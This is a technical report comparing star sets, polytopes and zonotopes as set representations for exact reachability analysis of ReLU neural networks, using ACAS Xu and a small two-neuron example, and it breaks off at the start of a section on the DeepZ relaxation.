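# Star sets compared with polytopes and zonotopes for neural network reachability

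## What a ReLU network asks of a set representation

Reachability analysis of a neural network finds every output that the network can give for inputs from a stated set. Testing can check only finitely many inputs, and even a narrow range contains infinitely many. Reachability analysis instead passes the whole range through the network, layer by layer, as a geometric object. A program can store that object as a list of the flat faces that bound it, as a list of its corners, or as the image of a simpler shape. The choice determines which steps of the analysis are exact, which take little computation, and how fast the stored description grows.

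### The network, its reachable set and safety

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines each layer of a feed-forward network by a weight matrix, a bias vector and an activation function. Layer i takes the previous layer's output yᵢ₋₁, computes the pre-activations z = Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, and applies the activation function to get yᵢ. In a ReLU network, that function is max(0, x), applied to each neuron separately, so positive pre-activations stay the same and negative ones become 0. The output layer usually has no ReLU. One of Bollig's examples has two inputs and three hidden neurons, with pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. Adding the first two neuron outputs and subtracting the third gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the maximum of x₁ and x₂.

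Once we know which neurons have positive input and which have negative, the network is a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector). All the difficulty comes from neurons switching between the two cases as the input varies. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, that a ReLU turns a union of polytopes into another union of polytopes. So if the input set X is a polytope, the exact reachable set (all outputs f(x) for x in X) consists of finitely many convex pieces.

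A safety specification defines a set U of outputs that must never occur, usually by linear inequalities. The network is safe on X if its reachable set does not intersect U. An over-approximation, which contains the true reachable set and perhaps more, can also prove safety, because if it does not intersect U, neither does the true set. If it does intersect U, however, the overlap may lie entirely outside the true set, so the method has to return "unknown", which exact analysis never does.

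The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original form was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is inconveniently large for certified avionics. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

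Katz and colleagues consider the 1.5 million simulated encounters run in earlier certification work insufficient for networks whose inputs vary continuously, so they stated ten properties instead. In property 3, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and closing fast, and "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The input set is a five-dimensional box. Four inequalities define the unsafe set, where the "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the other four scores. The property held on all 42 networks they checked. Property 8, which concerns keeping to a weak left turn when vertical separation is large, failed. Their solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the table.

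Five dimensions are too many to draw, so the running example is a much smaller network. Its inputs α₁ and α₂ each range over [−1, 1], its pre-activations are z₁ = α₁ + α₂ and z₂ = α₁ − α₂, and each pre-activation passes through a ReLU. The corner α = (1, 1) of the input square maps to z = (2, 0) and the opposite corner to (−2, 0), while the other two corners map to (0, 2) and (0, −2). Both neurons are therefore unstable, meaning that each one's input takes both positive and negative values over the current set.

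### Four descriptions of a convex set

A halfspace polytope, or H-polytope, is a bounded set of the form {x : Ax ≤ b}, with m inequalities in n dimensions. Each inequality restricts the set to one side of a flat surface. The input square of the running example needs four inequalities: α₁ ≤ 1, −α₁ ≤ 1, α₂ ≤ 1 and −α₂ ≤ 1.

A vertex polytope, or V-polytope, describes a set as all the weighted averages of r corner points. In the plane, this is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around nails at those points. For the square, the points are its four corners.

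A zonotope is the set {c + Gα : α ∈ [−1, 1]ᵖ}, where c is the centre and the p columns of the matrix G are the generators. It contains every point that can be reached from c by moving along each generator, forwards or backwards, by any amount up to its full length and independently of the others. Equivalently, it is an affine image of a p-dimensional box. For the input square, c is zero and G is the identity matrix. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, note that every zonotope also has an H-polytope and a V-polytope description, but that the zonotope form is usually much more compact.

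A star set keeps the formula c + Gα but replaces the box with an arbitrary polytope, giving the set {c + Gα : Cα ≤ d}. The q inequalities Cα ≤ d are its predicate. The predicate can constrain the coefficients jointly, for instance by forbidding α₁ and α₂ to be large at once. In the shadow picture, a star set is the shadow of a box with pieces cut off. For the square, c is again 0, G is the identity, and the predicate is the four inequalities above. The general definition of a star set allows any predicate, but *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, restricts it to linear inequalities. This report uses "star set" in that narrower sense and also requires the predicate to be bounded.

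### The operations, and where exact analysis calls them

Exact analysis runs the network on a set as it would on a single point, except that it splits the set in two whenever a neuron's input is positive for some points in the set and negative for others. The pseudocode below condenses the procedure in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020). Capitals mark the steps whose implementation depends on the set representation.

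```
pieces ← { CONVERT(X) }
for each layer i:
    replace every Θ in pieces by AFFINE(Θ, W_i, b_i)
    for each ReLU neuron j of layer i:
        next ← { }
        for each Θ in pieces:
            if SIGN(Θ, j) is "never negative":  add Θ to next
            if SIGN(Θ, j) is "never positive":  add ZERO(Θ, j) to next
            if SIGN(Θ, j) is "both":
                add CUT(Θ, z_j ≥ 0) to next
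                add ZERO(CUT(Θ, z_j ≤ 0), j) to next
        pieces ← next
if MEETS(Θ, U) for any Θ in pieces: answer "unsafe"
otherwise: answer "safe"
```

The conversion in the table's first row happens once and is easy for the inputs that matter here, which are boxes, because a box can be written directly in all four forms. The other operations are repeated, and the last column gives the number of times each one runs between the input set and a single final piece of an ACAS Xu network's output set.

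| Operation | What it does to the set | Calls per final piece, ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| AFFINE | applies a layer's weights and bias to every point | 7 |
| SIGN | finds whether coordinate j can be positive, negative or both | 300 |
| CUT | keeps the part where coordinate j is at least 0, or at most 0 | once per unstable neuron |
| ZERO | sets coordinate j to 0 in every point | once per neuron switched off |
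| MEETS | tests whether the set and the unsafe set share a point | 1 |

Some of these operations reduce to others. Setting the j-th coordinate to zero is a linear map whose matrix is the identity with the j-th 1 replaced by 0. That matrix has no inverse, which will matter for H-polytopes. To test a set against U, one cuts the set by each inequality of U and checks whether anything is left, so a representation also needs an emptiness test. To find the sign of zⱼ, one computes its smallest and largest values over the set. Tran and colleagues compute these ranges before processing a layer's neurons, because a neuron with a settled sign does not need to be split on.

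The two halves of a split overlap where zⱼ = 0, which is harmless because both branches of the ReLU give 0 there.

In the running example, the procedure applies one affine map and then processes two unstable neurons, so each representation must handle cuts at z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 to produce the exact image, a triangle.

The pseudocode above finishes each layer before starting the next. Bak and colleagues instead keep a waiting list of unfinished sets and can stop at the first piece that touches U. Both methods use the same set operations.

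### Closure and the cost of an update

Saying that a representation "cannot do" an operation can mean either that the family of sets is not closed under the operation or that the operation takes too much computation. A family is closed under an operation if the result always belongs to the family. The amount of computation depends on the stored description, because the operation has to turn the numbers that describe the old set into numbers that describe the new one. A family can be closed under an operation that takes an impractical amount of computation.

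H-polytopes, V-polytopes and star sets are three ways of describing the same family of sets. Any bounded polytope is a star set with c = 0, G equal to the identity, and the polytope's own inequalities as the predicate. Conversely, every star set is a polytope, because an affine image of a polytope is always a polytope. All three are therefore closed under the same operations, and in practice they differ only in how much computation those operations take. For example, a program can cut an H-polytope with a halfspace by appending one inequality, but to get the same set from a V-polytope it has to discard the corners outside the halfspace and compute the new ones that the cut creates.

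Zonotopes are a smaller family than polytopes. Bak and colleagues remark that a triangle is not a zonotope, because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre. When an operation produces a triangle, no zonotope can represent it exactly, so a verifier must either over-approximate it or switch to another representation.

Althoff and colleagues compare about a dozen set representations. For each operation, they give a running time if a formula exists, and otherwise mark the representation as either "closed, but no closed-form expression" or "not closed". For the intersection of two sets, they list constant time for H-polytopes and super-polynomial time for V-polytopes, and they mark zonotopes as not closed. Although star sets are used for this operation, they are marked as having no closed-form expression because the comparison allows arbitrary predicates. With linear predicates, there is a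 short formula for intersecting a star set with a halfspace.

The same comparison lists every convex family as not closed under union. Suppose that a single input α in [−1, 1] feeds two neurons with pre-activations α and −α. At most one of them is positive at a time, so the outputs after the ReLUs form an L, with a unit segment along each axis. That set is not convex, so none of the four representations can hold it as one object. The pseudocode therefore keeps a list of convex pieces and represents each piece separately.

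### No representation removes the worst case

Deciding whether some input in X leads to an output in U is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues argued this by reducing from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. A single ReLU can express a clause, because 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 if at least one of three 0-or-1 inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this value for every clause in parallel and add the results. The formula has a solution exactly when some assignment of 0s and 1s to the inputs makes the sum equal the number of clauses.

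Their proof gave no bound on the size of the input that a solver would have to guess, and its method of turning real-valued inputs into truth values was faulty. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired both gaps in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. In the repaired proof of membership in NP, the solver guesses whether each neuron's ReLU is on or off, rather than guessing an input. Once these states are fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, in which a linear function is maximised subject to linear inequalities, and it can be solved in polynomial time. The hardness comes from the number of on-off patterns, so reachability can be decided in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons.

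The problem remains hard even when the shape of the network is restricted. Sälzer and Lange show that it is still NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, with convex input and target sets. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that it is NP-hard even with a single input if the depth may grow. They also study enumerating every region on which the network is affine. For d inputs, ℓ layers and n hidden neurons, the running time of this method grows like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. This is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard 3-SAT is.

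These bounds hold for any algorithm, however it stores its sets. A better representation reduces the computation needed to follow one on-off pattern through the network, but it does not reduce the number of patterns. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses star sets through the verification tool NNV, still describes exact star-set analysis as often infeasible for high-dimensional systems or very large networks. Exact analysis is feasible in some cases because a typical input set triggers far fewer patterns than the 2ᴺ that N neurons would allow. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, there are often few enough patterns to go through one by one, provided that each operation on each piece is fast.

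## Affine maps: cheap for zonotopes and star sets, often costly for polytopes

Every layer begins with an affine map, y = Wx + b, and a path through an ACAS Xu network contains seven such maps. The matrix W has k rows and n columns, so it maps points with n coordinates to points with k coordinates. Because b is now the bias vector, the inequalities of an H-polytope become Ax ≤ d. The table lists what a program must compute in each case, for p generators, r corners and m inequalities.

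| Representation | Description of the image | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | Wc + b and WG | kn(p + 1) |
| Star set | Wc + b and WG, with the same predicate | kn(p + 1) |
| V-polytope | Wv + b for every corner v | knr |
| H-polytope, W invertible | AW⁻¹(y − b) ≤ d | about mn², plus one matrix inversion per layer |
| H-polytope, W merges no points of the set | the same with a left inverse, plus equalities | polynomial |
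| H-polytope, W merges points | new inequalities, found by eliminating variables | exponential in the worst case |

### Zonotopes, star sets and vertex lists

A zonotope and a star set both store their points in the form c + Gα. Applying the layer to such a point gives

W(c + Gα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)α,

which is again a centre plus a matrix times the same α. The map does not touch the restrictions on α, so the program replaces c by Wc + b, replaces G by WG, and keeps the predicate as it is. The equation holds for each point separately, so the result is exact, and it holds for any W, square or not, invertible or not.

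In the running example, W has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The old G is the identity, so the new G is W, while c stays 0 and the predicate keeps its four inequalities. The result is a diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), although the stored description lists neither its corners nor its edges.

The product WG takes knp multiplications and Wc takes another kn. Bak and colleagues point out that five generators are enough for an ACAS Xu input set, one per input, so a layer from 50 neurons to 50 takes 50 × 50 × 6 = 15,000 multiplications. All seven layers together take 78,000, the same as running the network on six individual points. The count doesn't depend on the number of inequalities in the predicate, so mapping a star set after a hundred cuts takes no more multiplications than mapping the original box. Switching a neuron off takes even less work, because the program only overwrites one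 row of c and one row of G with zeros.

The literature uses several names for this representation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) calls it an AH-polytope, meaning an affine image of an H-polytope, and gives "linear star set", "affine form" and "symbolic orthogonal projection" as other names.

For a V-polytope, the program applies the layer to each corner. This is enough because affine maps preserve weighted averages. If x is a weighted average of the corners, then Wx + b is the same weighted average of their images. The five-dimensional input box of an ACAS Xu network has 32 corners, so a 50-by-50 layer takes 80,000 multiplications, about five times as many as for a star set. Some of the mapped points may no longer be corners. These points lengthen the list without changing the polytope, and they can be identified by solving one linear program per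 point. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) describes an over-approximate method built on vertex lists, and removing these points is the last of its five steps.

V-polytopes can have too many vertices, r, to compute with. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, a box of inputs has 784 dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices, roughly 10²³⁶, which is too many for any computer to list, let alone map.

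### Halfspace polytopes when no points merge

An H-polytope can describe a box in n dimensions with only 2n inequalities. Computing the box's image under an affine map is harder, because the inequalities restrict x while the image consists of points y. To get inequalities on y, the program has to express x in terms of y.

If W is square and invertible, each y comes from exactly one x, namely W⁻¹(y − b), and substituting that into Ax ≤ d gives AW⁻¹(y − b) ≤ d. The number of inequalities stays the same. In the running example, α₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and α₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2, so the bounds on α₁ and α₂ become −2 ≤ z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2, which give the four edges of the diamond. Inverting W takes on the order of n³ operations, but W is the same for every piece that passes through the layer, so it only has to be inverted once.

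Few networks have square weight matrices in every layer. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network maps five coordinates to 50, and its 50-by-5 weight matrix W has no inverse. If the columns of W are linearly independent, though, W has a left inverse L, with LW = I, and x = L(y − b) still recovers the input. The inequalities become AL(y − b) ≤ d. The image lies in a five-dimensional affine subspace of the 50-dimensional output space, so its description also needs equalities that specify this subspace. These are (I − WL)(y − b) = 0, of which 45 are independent.

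In the small network with pre-activations α and −α, the image before the ReLUs is the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). One left inverse selects the first coordinate, which gives −1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1. These inequalities describe an infinite vertical strip, and adding the equality z₁ + z₂ = 0 reduces it to the segment. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, give the left-inverse formula with the inequalities only. This is correct for square matrices, but for all others it gives an unbounded set like the strip.

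In deeper layers, it matters only whether W maps different points of the current set to the same point. Suppose the set lies in a flat space of points x₀ + Bu, where the columns of B are independent directions and u holds the coordinates within that space. The image consists of the points (Wx₀ + b) + WBu. If the columns of WB are still independent, WB has a left inverse, so u can be recovered from y and the same construction as before applies. A program could also avoid computing the left inverse by keeping u as its variable and storing the inequalities A(x₀ + Bu) ≤ d. It would then be storing a star set with x₀ as the centre and the columns of B as the generators.

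Bak and colleagues write that affine transformations of polytopes "require converting between a half-space and vertex representation". This is a fair description of general-purpose software, but it is too strong as a mathematical claim. Pieces of an ACAS Xu input set have at most five dimensions, and a 50-by-50 weight matrix merges points of a five-dimensional set only if its entries satisfy a special linear relation. Merging becomes unavoidable when a five-dimensional piece reaches a layer with fewer than five neurons switched on, because fewer than five output coordinates can then vary. It is also unavoidable in any network whose first layer is narrower than its input, such as one that maps an input box of 784 pixels to 50 neurons.

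### Eliminating variables

When W maps different inputs x to the same y, x can't be recovered from y alone. The image is the set of all y for which some x satisfies both Ax ≤ d and y = Wx + b. To get an H-polytope, the program has to find inequalities on y alone that hold exactly when such an x exists. It can use the equations to solve for some coordinates of x and substitute them away. It must then eliminate from the inequalities the remaining coordinates, of which there are at least 734 for the layer from 784 pixels to 50 neurons. This amounts to projecting a polytope onto the space of y.

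The classical procedure is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which Fourier described in the 1820s and Motzkin rediscovered in 1936. To eliminate a variable t, it rewrites each inequality that contains t as either an upper or a lower bound on t. A suitable t exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. The procedure therefore replaces the inequalities containing t with one new inequality for each pair of a lower and an upper bound, and keeps the rest.

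The running example needs one such step. Cutting the diamond at z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 leaves the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, −2), described by z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 and z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2. The second neuron is off on this triangle, so the ReLU sets z₂ to 0 and maps all points on the same vertical line to one point. To eliminate z₂, we combine its only lower bound, z₂ ≥ z₁ − 2, with its only upper bound, z₂ ≤ 0, which gives z₁ − 2 ≤ 0. The remaining inequality, z₁ ≥ 0, doesn't contain z₂ and stays unchanged, so the result is 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2. Adding the equality z₂ = 0 places this segment on the horizontal axis.

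Setting z₂ = 0 in the original inequalities would have given the same answer here, but only because the triangle is widest along the z₁ axis. This shortcut fails for the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, −1), whose inequalities are z₂ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ −z₁/2 and z₂ ≤ 1 − z₁. Setting z₂ = 0 gives 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1, which is the slice of the triangle along the axis. Elimination pairs the lower bound on z₂ with each of the two upper bounds and gives 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2, the full shadow. A verifier that used the slice would miss reachable outputs and could declare an unsafe network safe.

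The number of inequalities can grow very quickly in this procedure. If half of m inequalities are lower bounds and half are upper bounds, eliminating one variable produces m²/4 new ones. At that rate, 100 inequalities would become 2,500 after one variable, about 1.6 million after two, and 6 × 10¹¹ after three. Many of these are redundant, and a program can find and delete those by solving linear programs, but that does not always help. Tiwary (2008) notes in *Complexity of Computing the Projection of Polytopes* that the intermediate polytopes can have exponentially many facets (flat faces of the highest dimension) even when the final projection has only a few.

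### The detour through vertices

Another method avoids the intermediate polytopes. It converts the H-polytope into a V-polytope, maps the corners, which is easy, and converts the result back into inequalities. Liu and colleagues use this method for every affine map of an H-polytope in the implementation that accompanies their survey.

Converting a polytope from inequalities to corners, or back, can make its description exponentially larger. A box in n dimensions has 2n facets and 2ⁿ corners, so in 50 dimensions 100 inequalities become about 10¹⁵ points. The n-dimensional version of a diamond has 2n corners and 2ⁿ facets, so its description grows just as much when converted from corners to inequalities. Sadraddini and Tedrake consider converting between the two forms often impractical beyond two or three dimensions.

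That assessment is somewhat harsh for ACAS Xu, whose five-dimensional input box has only 32 corners. The box has ten facets, and one cut for each of the 300 neurons could bring the total to at most 310. By the upper bound theorem, a five-dimensional polytope with 310 facets has at most 93,942 corners, and a computer can easily handle one such polytope. The heavy computation comes from converting between facets and corners, in both directions, for every piece in every layer, whereas a star set needs a single matrix product each time.

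According to Tiwary, nobody has found a polynomial algorithm for listing the corners of an H-polytope or proved that the problem is NP-hard. Listing the facets of a polytope from its corners is equally hard, up to some linear programming. "Polynomial" is meant here in the output-sensitive sense, where running time may grow with the length of the answer as well as the input, because writing out 2ⁿ corners takes exponential time however one finds them.

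### Closed under affine maps, but hard to compute

The image of a polytope under an affine map is always a polytope, so inequalities describing it exist, but they can be hard to compute. This difficulty has led to the common but false statement that polytopes, or at least H-polytopes, are not closed under affine maps.

The confusion may come from comparison tables. Althoff and colleagues give a running time of order n³ for linear maps of H-polytopes, with a footnote that limits it to square matrices of full rank. Readers could easily take the footnote to mean that H-polytopes are not closed under other linear maps. Kochdumper and Althoff (2023) explain their own table more fully in *Constrained polynomial zonotopes*: H-polytopes are closed under linear maps, but a closed-form rule exists only for invertible matrices, and they do not count iterative procedures such as Fourier–Motzkin elimination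 as closed-form.

Tiwary proved that finding the inequalities is hard for projections. Given one H-polytope in the variables x and y and a second in x alone, it is NP-complete to decide whether the second differs from the projection of the first onto x. Unless P = NP, then, no algorithm can list the facets of a projected H-polytope in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. Such an algorithm would solve the decision problem in polynomial time, because one could run it for the longest time it would need to list the second polytope's facets and then compare the results.

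The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether an H-polytope P₁ fails to lie inside a V-polytope P₂, which Freund and Orlin showed to be hard in 1985. The intersection of P₁ and P₂ consists of the points x that satisfy P₁'s inequalities and are weighted averages of P₂'s corners. With the weights added as extra variables, these conditions define an H-polytope with a short description. Projecting the weights away gives the intersection in terms of x, which equals P₁ exactly when P₁ lies inside P₂. Listing the corners of the projection instead of its facets is also NP-hard, but listing both together is no harder than converting between facets and corners, the problem whose status is open.

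A second result concerns Minkowski sums. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every x + y with x from the first set and y from the second. *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* (Tiwary, 2008) proves that, for H-polytopes P₁, P₂ and Q, deciding whether P₁ + P₂ differs from Q is NP-complete. Again, no output-sensitive polynomial algorithm can list the facets of the sum unless P = NP. The sum can be written as the image of one H-polytope under an affine map. The stacked vectors (x, y) form an H-polytope defined by the inequalities of both sets, and the map applies the matrix that adds the two halves of each vector. This matrix maps some distinct points to the same point, and a network layer could contain such a matrix.

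Tiwary starts the second proof from the known hard problem of deciding whether a list of a polyhedron's corners is complete, where the polyhedron may be unbounded. He rotates the polyhedron so that no two corners have the same height, then slices it horizontally at two known corners that are consecutive in height and halfway between them. The middle slice, scaled by two, equals the Minkowski sum of the outer slices exactly when no unknown corner lies between them. So a fast test of whether one polytope is the Minkowski sum of two others, applied to each gap, would detect any missing corner.

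These theorems concern polytopes whose dimension grows without limit. They do not apply when the number of dimensions is fixed, as with the five of ACAS Xu, because converting to corners and back then takes polynomial time. Even when the dimension grows, Tiwary shows that an output-sensitive polynomial algorithm can list the facets of a projection if none of the directions that it flattens is parallel to a face of the polytope. Randomly chosen directions meet this condition with probability 1, but the directions flattened in a ReLU network are not random. Switching off neuron j flattens the direction of the zⱼ axis. If the verifier has already cut the set at another neuron i of the same layer, the cut left a face on which zᵢ = 0, and when the set extends along the zⱼ axis, so does that face. In the running example, the z₂ axis and the triangle's edge z₁ = 0 are both vertical. Tiwary's result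 therefore does not cover the projections that ReLU splitting produces in this way, though it does not follow that those projections are hard.

A star set represents a projection without computing it, so finding its facets would still require solving the full elimination problem. A verifier needs only bounds and emptiness tests, both of which it can get from the predicate by linear programming. Some other tests do become harder in this form. Testing whether one star set lies inside another, for example to discard a piece that an earlier piece already covers, is hard in general. Sadraddini and Tedrake give a linear program that can confirm containment but may miss cases where it holds. Testing whether a star set lies inside an H-polytope remains easy.

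If the result need not be exact, a user can also get inequalities for the image by fixing the directions of the new facets in advance. For each direction, a linear program finds how far the image extends, and the resulting inequalities enclose the image, usually loosely. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) chooses the directions from the singular value decomposition of W, which shows the axes along which the layer stretches its input most, so that the enclosure roughly follows the shape of the image.

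### A verifier built on halfspace polytopes

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, built an exact method that uses only H-polytopes. It handles a whole layer at once, going through all 2ⁿ on-off patterns of the layer's n neurons and finding the inputs that produce each pattern. Finding these inputs needs no elimination, because the condition that neuron j is on, Wⱼx + bⱼ ≥ 0 with Wⱼ the j-th row of W, is already an inequality on x. The method adds n such inequalities to Ax ≤ d, discards the pattern if no x satisfies them all, and otherwise maps the remaining polytope through the layer.

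The algorithm printed by Xiang and colleagues maps each polytope by W and b but omits a step from their derivation, which sets the coordinates of the switched-off neurons to zero. That step matters here because it can map different points to the same point. Liu and colleagues include it in their account of the method, as multiplication by a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. Xiang and colleagues' code probably included it too, since all 8,000 outputs they sampled were inside the computed set.

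The demonstration network has three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven neurons and two outputs, with random weights. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so the input set is a cube. In principle the method could produce 2⁴⁹ polyhedra, more than 500 trillion, but it produced 20 after the first layer and 1,250 at the output. The computation took about 1,238 seconds in Matlab with the Multi-Parametric Toolbox on a 1.6 GHz personal computer, or about one second per final polyhedron. The polyhedra can be processed independently, and spreading the work over four cores reduced the time to about 705 seconds. Checking safety was simple once the output set had been computed. The set did not intersect an unsafe square centred at (0, 0), but it overlapped another centred at (0, 5).

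The affine maps may not be the only reason the method took as long as twenty minutes for 49 neurons. In the first layer, it tests 128 patterns to find the 20 that occur. Seven planes can divide a cube into at most 64 regions, so at least half of those tests were bound to fail, and the method repeats all 128 for every polyhedron in every later hidden layer. Splitting one neuron at a time, as Bak and colleagues do, avoids most of these tests with any set representation. Xiang and colleagues report only total times, so we can't tell how much of the time went to the tests and how much to the affine maps. Tran and colleagues identify the affine map as the computationally demanding operation that star sets avoid, and report a speed-up of more than 70 times over a polyhedron-based method on ACAS Xu. *NNV* (2020), which describes their verification tool, also lists easier halfspace cuts as an advantage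 of star sets. They have no such advantage over H-polytopes, because cutting an H-polytope only means appending an inequality, which takes no arithmetic.

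## Why a zonotope cannot hold one side of a ReLU split

After a layer's affine map, exact analysis cuts the set at every unstable neuron. A zonotope usually can't represent the resulting pieces, because every zonotope is symmetric about its center and most cuts destroy that symmetry.

### The symmetry of a zonotope

Let x = c + Gα be any point of a zonotope. The coefficients −α also lie in [−1, 1]ᵖ, so the zonotope contains c − Gα = 2c − x, the reflection of x through c. Every zonotope is therefore symmetric about its centre.

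A triangle is not symmetric about any point. If it were, reflection through that point would map corners to corners, and any corner that moved would swap places with another. Since there are three corners, at least one would stay fixed and so be the centre of symmetry. But the centre is the midpoint between any other point of the triangle and its image, and a corner is never the midpoint of two other points of the triangle.

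In the running example, the affine map produces the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first cut, at z₁ ≥ 0, leaves the triangle with corners (0, 2), (0, −2) and (2, 0), which is not a zonotope.

The exact image of the diamond under both ReLUs is also a triangle. Where z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0, the ReLUs leave the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) unchanged. Where only z₁ is positive, they map the diamond onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and where only z₂ is positive, onto the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2). They map the rest to the origin. The triangle contains both segments and the origin, so it is the whole reachable set, with area 2.

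### Cuts that do no harm

A box cut parallel to one of its sides is still a box. For example, cutting the input square at α₁ ≥ 0 leaves a rectangle with centre (½, 0) and generators (½, 0) and (0, 1). A first-layer neuron cuts the input box this way if only one of its weights is non-zero, so a zonotope can hold either side of a first split exactly in that case.

Only generators with a non-zero j-th entry can change zⱼ. If these are all parallel, they add up to a single segment. Cutting at zⱼ = 0 only shortens that segment, so both sides are still zonotopes.

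Now suppose that two of them are not parallel and that the side zⱼ ≥ 0 is symmetric. Reflection then swaps the slice at zⱼ = 0 with the slice at the largest value, zⱼ = u, so the two slices are equally wide in every direction. At zⱼ = u, every generator that changes zⱼ is at the end of its range, so a point can move only along the other generators. At zⱼ = 0, a point can also move forwards along one of the two non-parallel generators and compensate along the other, so that zⱼ stays at 0. The slice at 0 is therefore wider in that direction, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to the side zⱼ ≤ 0.

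Trained neurons usually have many non-zero weights, so this condition seldom holds. The exception is a network in which only one input varies. Each piece is then a line segment with one generator, so a zonotope can represent it exactly at any depth. The NP-hardness that Froese and colleagues proved for single-input networks comes entirely from the number of segments.

### Covering one piece with several zonotopes

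The impossibility concerns a single zonotope. Several zonotopes together can equal a triangle. The side midpoints of the exact image are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and each corner of the triangle forms a parallelogram with these three points:

- (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1)
- (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0)
- (0, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)

Each parallelogram has area 1 and lies inside the triangle. All three contain the small triangle between the midpoints, which has area ½. Counting it once instead of three times gives a combined area of 3 − 1 = 2, the area of the whole triangle.

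Two zonotopes would not be enough to cover the triangle exactly, since one of them would have to contain two of its corners. Because a zonotope is symmetric about its center, it would also contain the reflection of the side joining those corners, a parallel segment of the same length. The only such segment inside the triangle is the side itself, so this zonotope would be just that side, and the other would have to cover the rest of the triangle.

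Finitely many zonotopes can cover any polytope P exactly, as the following derivation shows. Let P have corners w₁, …, wᵣ and let x be any point of P. Define Zₓ as the set of all points

x + t₁(w₁ − x)/r + … + tᵣ(wᵣ − x)/r, with every tᵢ between 0 and 1.

This is a zonotope, and it lies inside P because each of its points is a weighted average of x and the corners. It also contains every point y of P that is close enough to x. Suppose the ray from x through y leaves P at a point e, and let s be the fraction of the way from x to e at which y lies. Since e is a weighted average of the corners, y = x + s(e − x) is in the zonotope whenever s is at most 1/r. The ray can leave P only through a face that does not contain x. All such faces are at least some fixed distance from x, so s is at most 1/r for every y close enough to x. Each point of P therefore has a zonotope inside P that contains all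 nearby points of P. Because P is closed and bounded, the Heine–Borel theorem implies that finitely many of these zonotopes cover P.

This argument does not usefully limit the number of zonotopes needed. If every cut turned each zonotope into a triangle that needed three new zonotopes, ten cuts would turn one zonotope into 3¹⁰ = 59,049, all for the same on-off pattern. Only one star set would be needed for that pattern.

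Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, also use a union of zonotopes, but theirs is approximate. They enclose the part of the set in each quadrant in its own zonotope, keeping the directions of the old generators and shortening them where possible. In their example, z₂ ranges from −2.5 to 4.5, and the zonotope for the part with z₂ ≥ 0 still reaches down to −1. Their formula shortens a generator only if moving from the set's extreme value along the generator's full length leaves the quadrant. In the running example, each generator takes z₁ from 2 exactly to 0, so the formula shortens neither, and their method encloses the triangle of area 2 in the entire diamond of area 8.

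### The DeepZ relaxation

Most zonotope verifiers keep a single zonotope and accept an over-approximation. Stable neurons, whose sign is settled, cause no error. The standard method for unstable neurons comes from the verifier DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). An earlier zonotope verifier, AI², used a general operation for joining two zonotopes into one, which Singh and colleagues describe as slow and imprecise.

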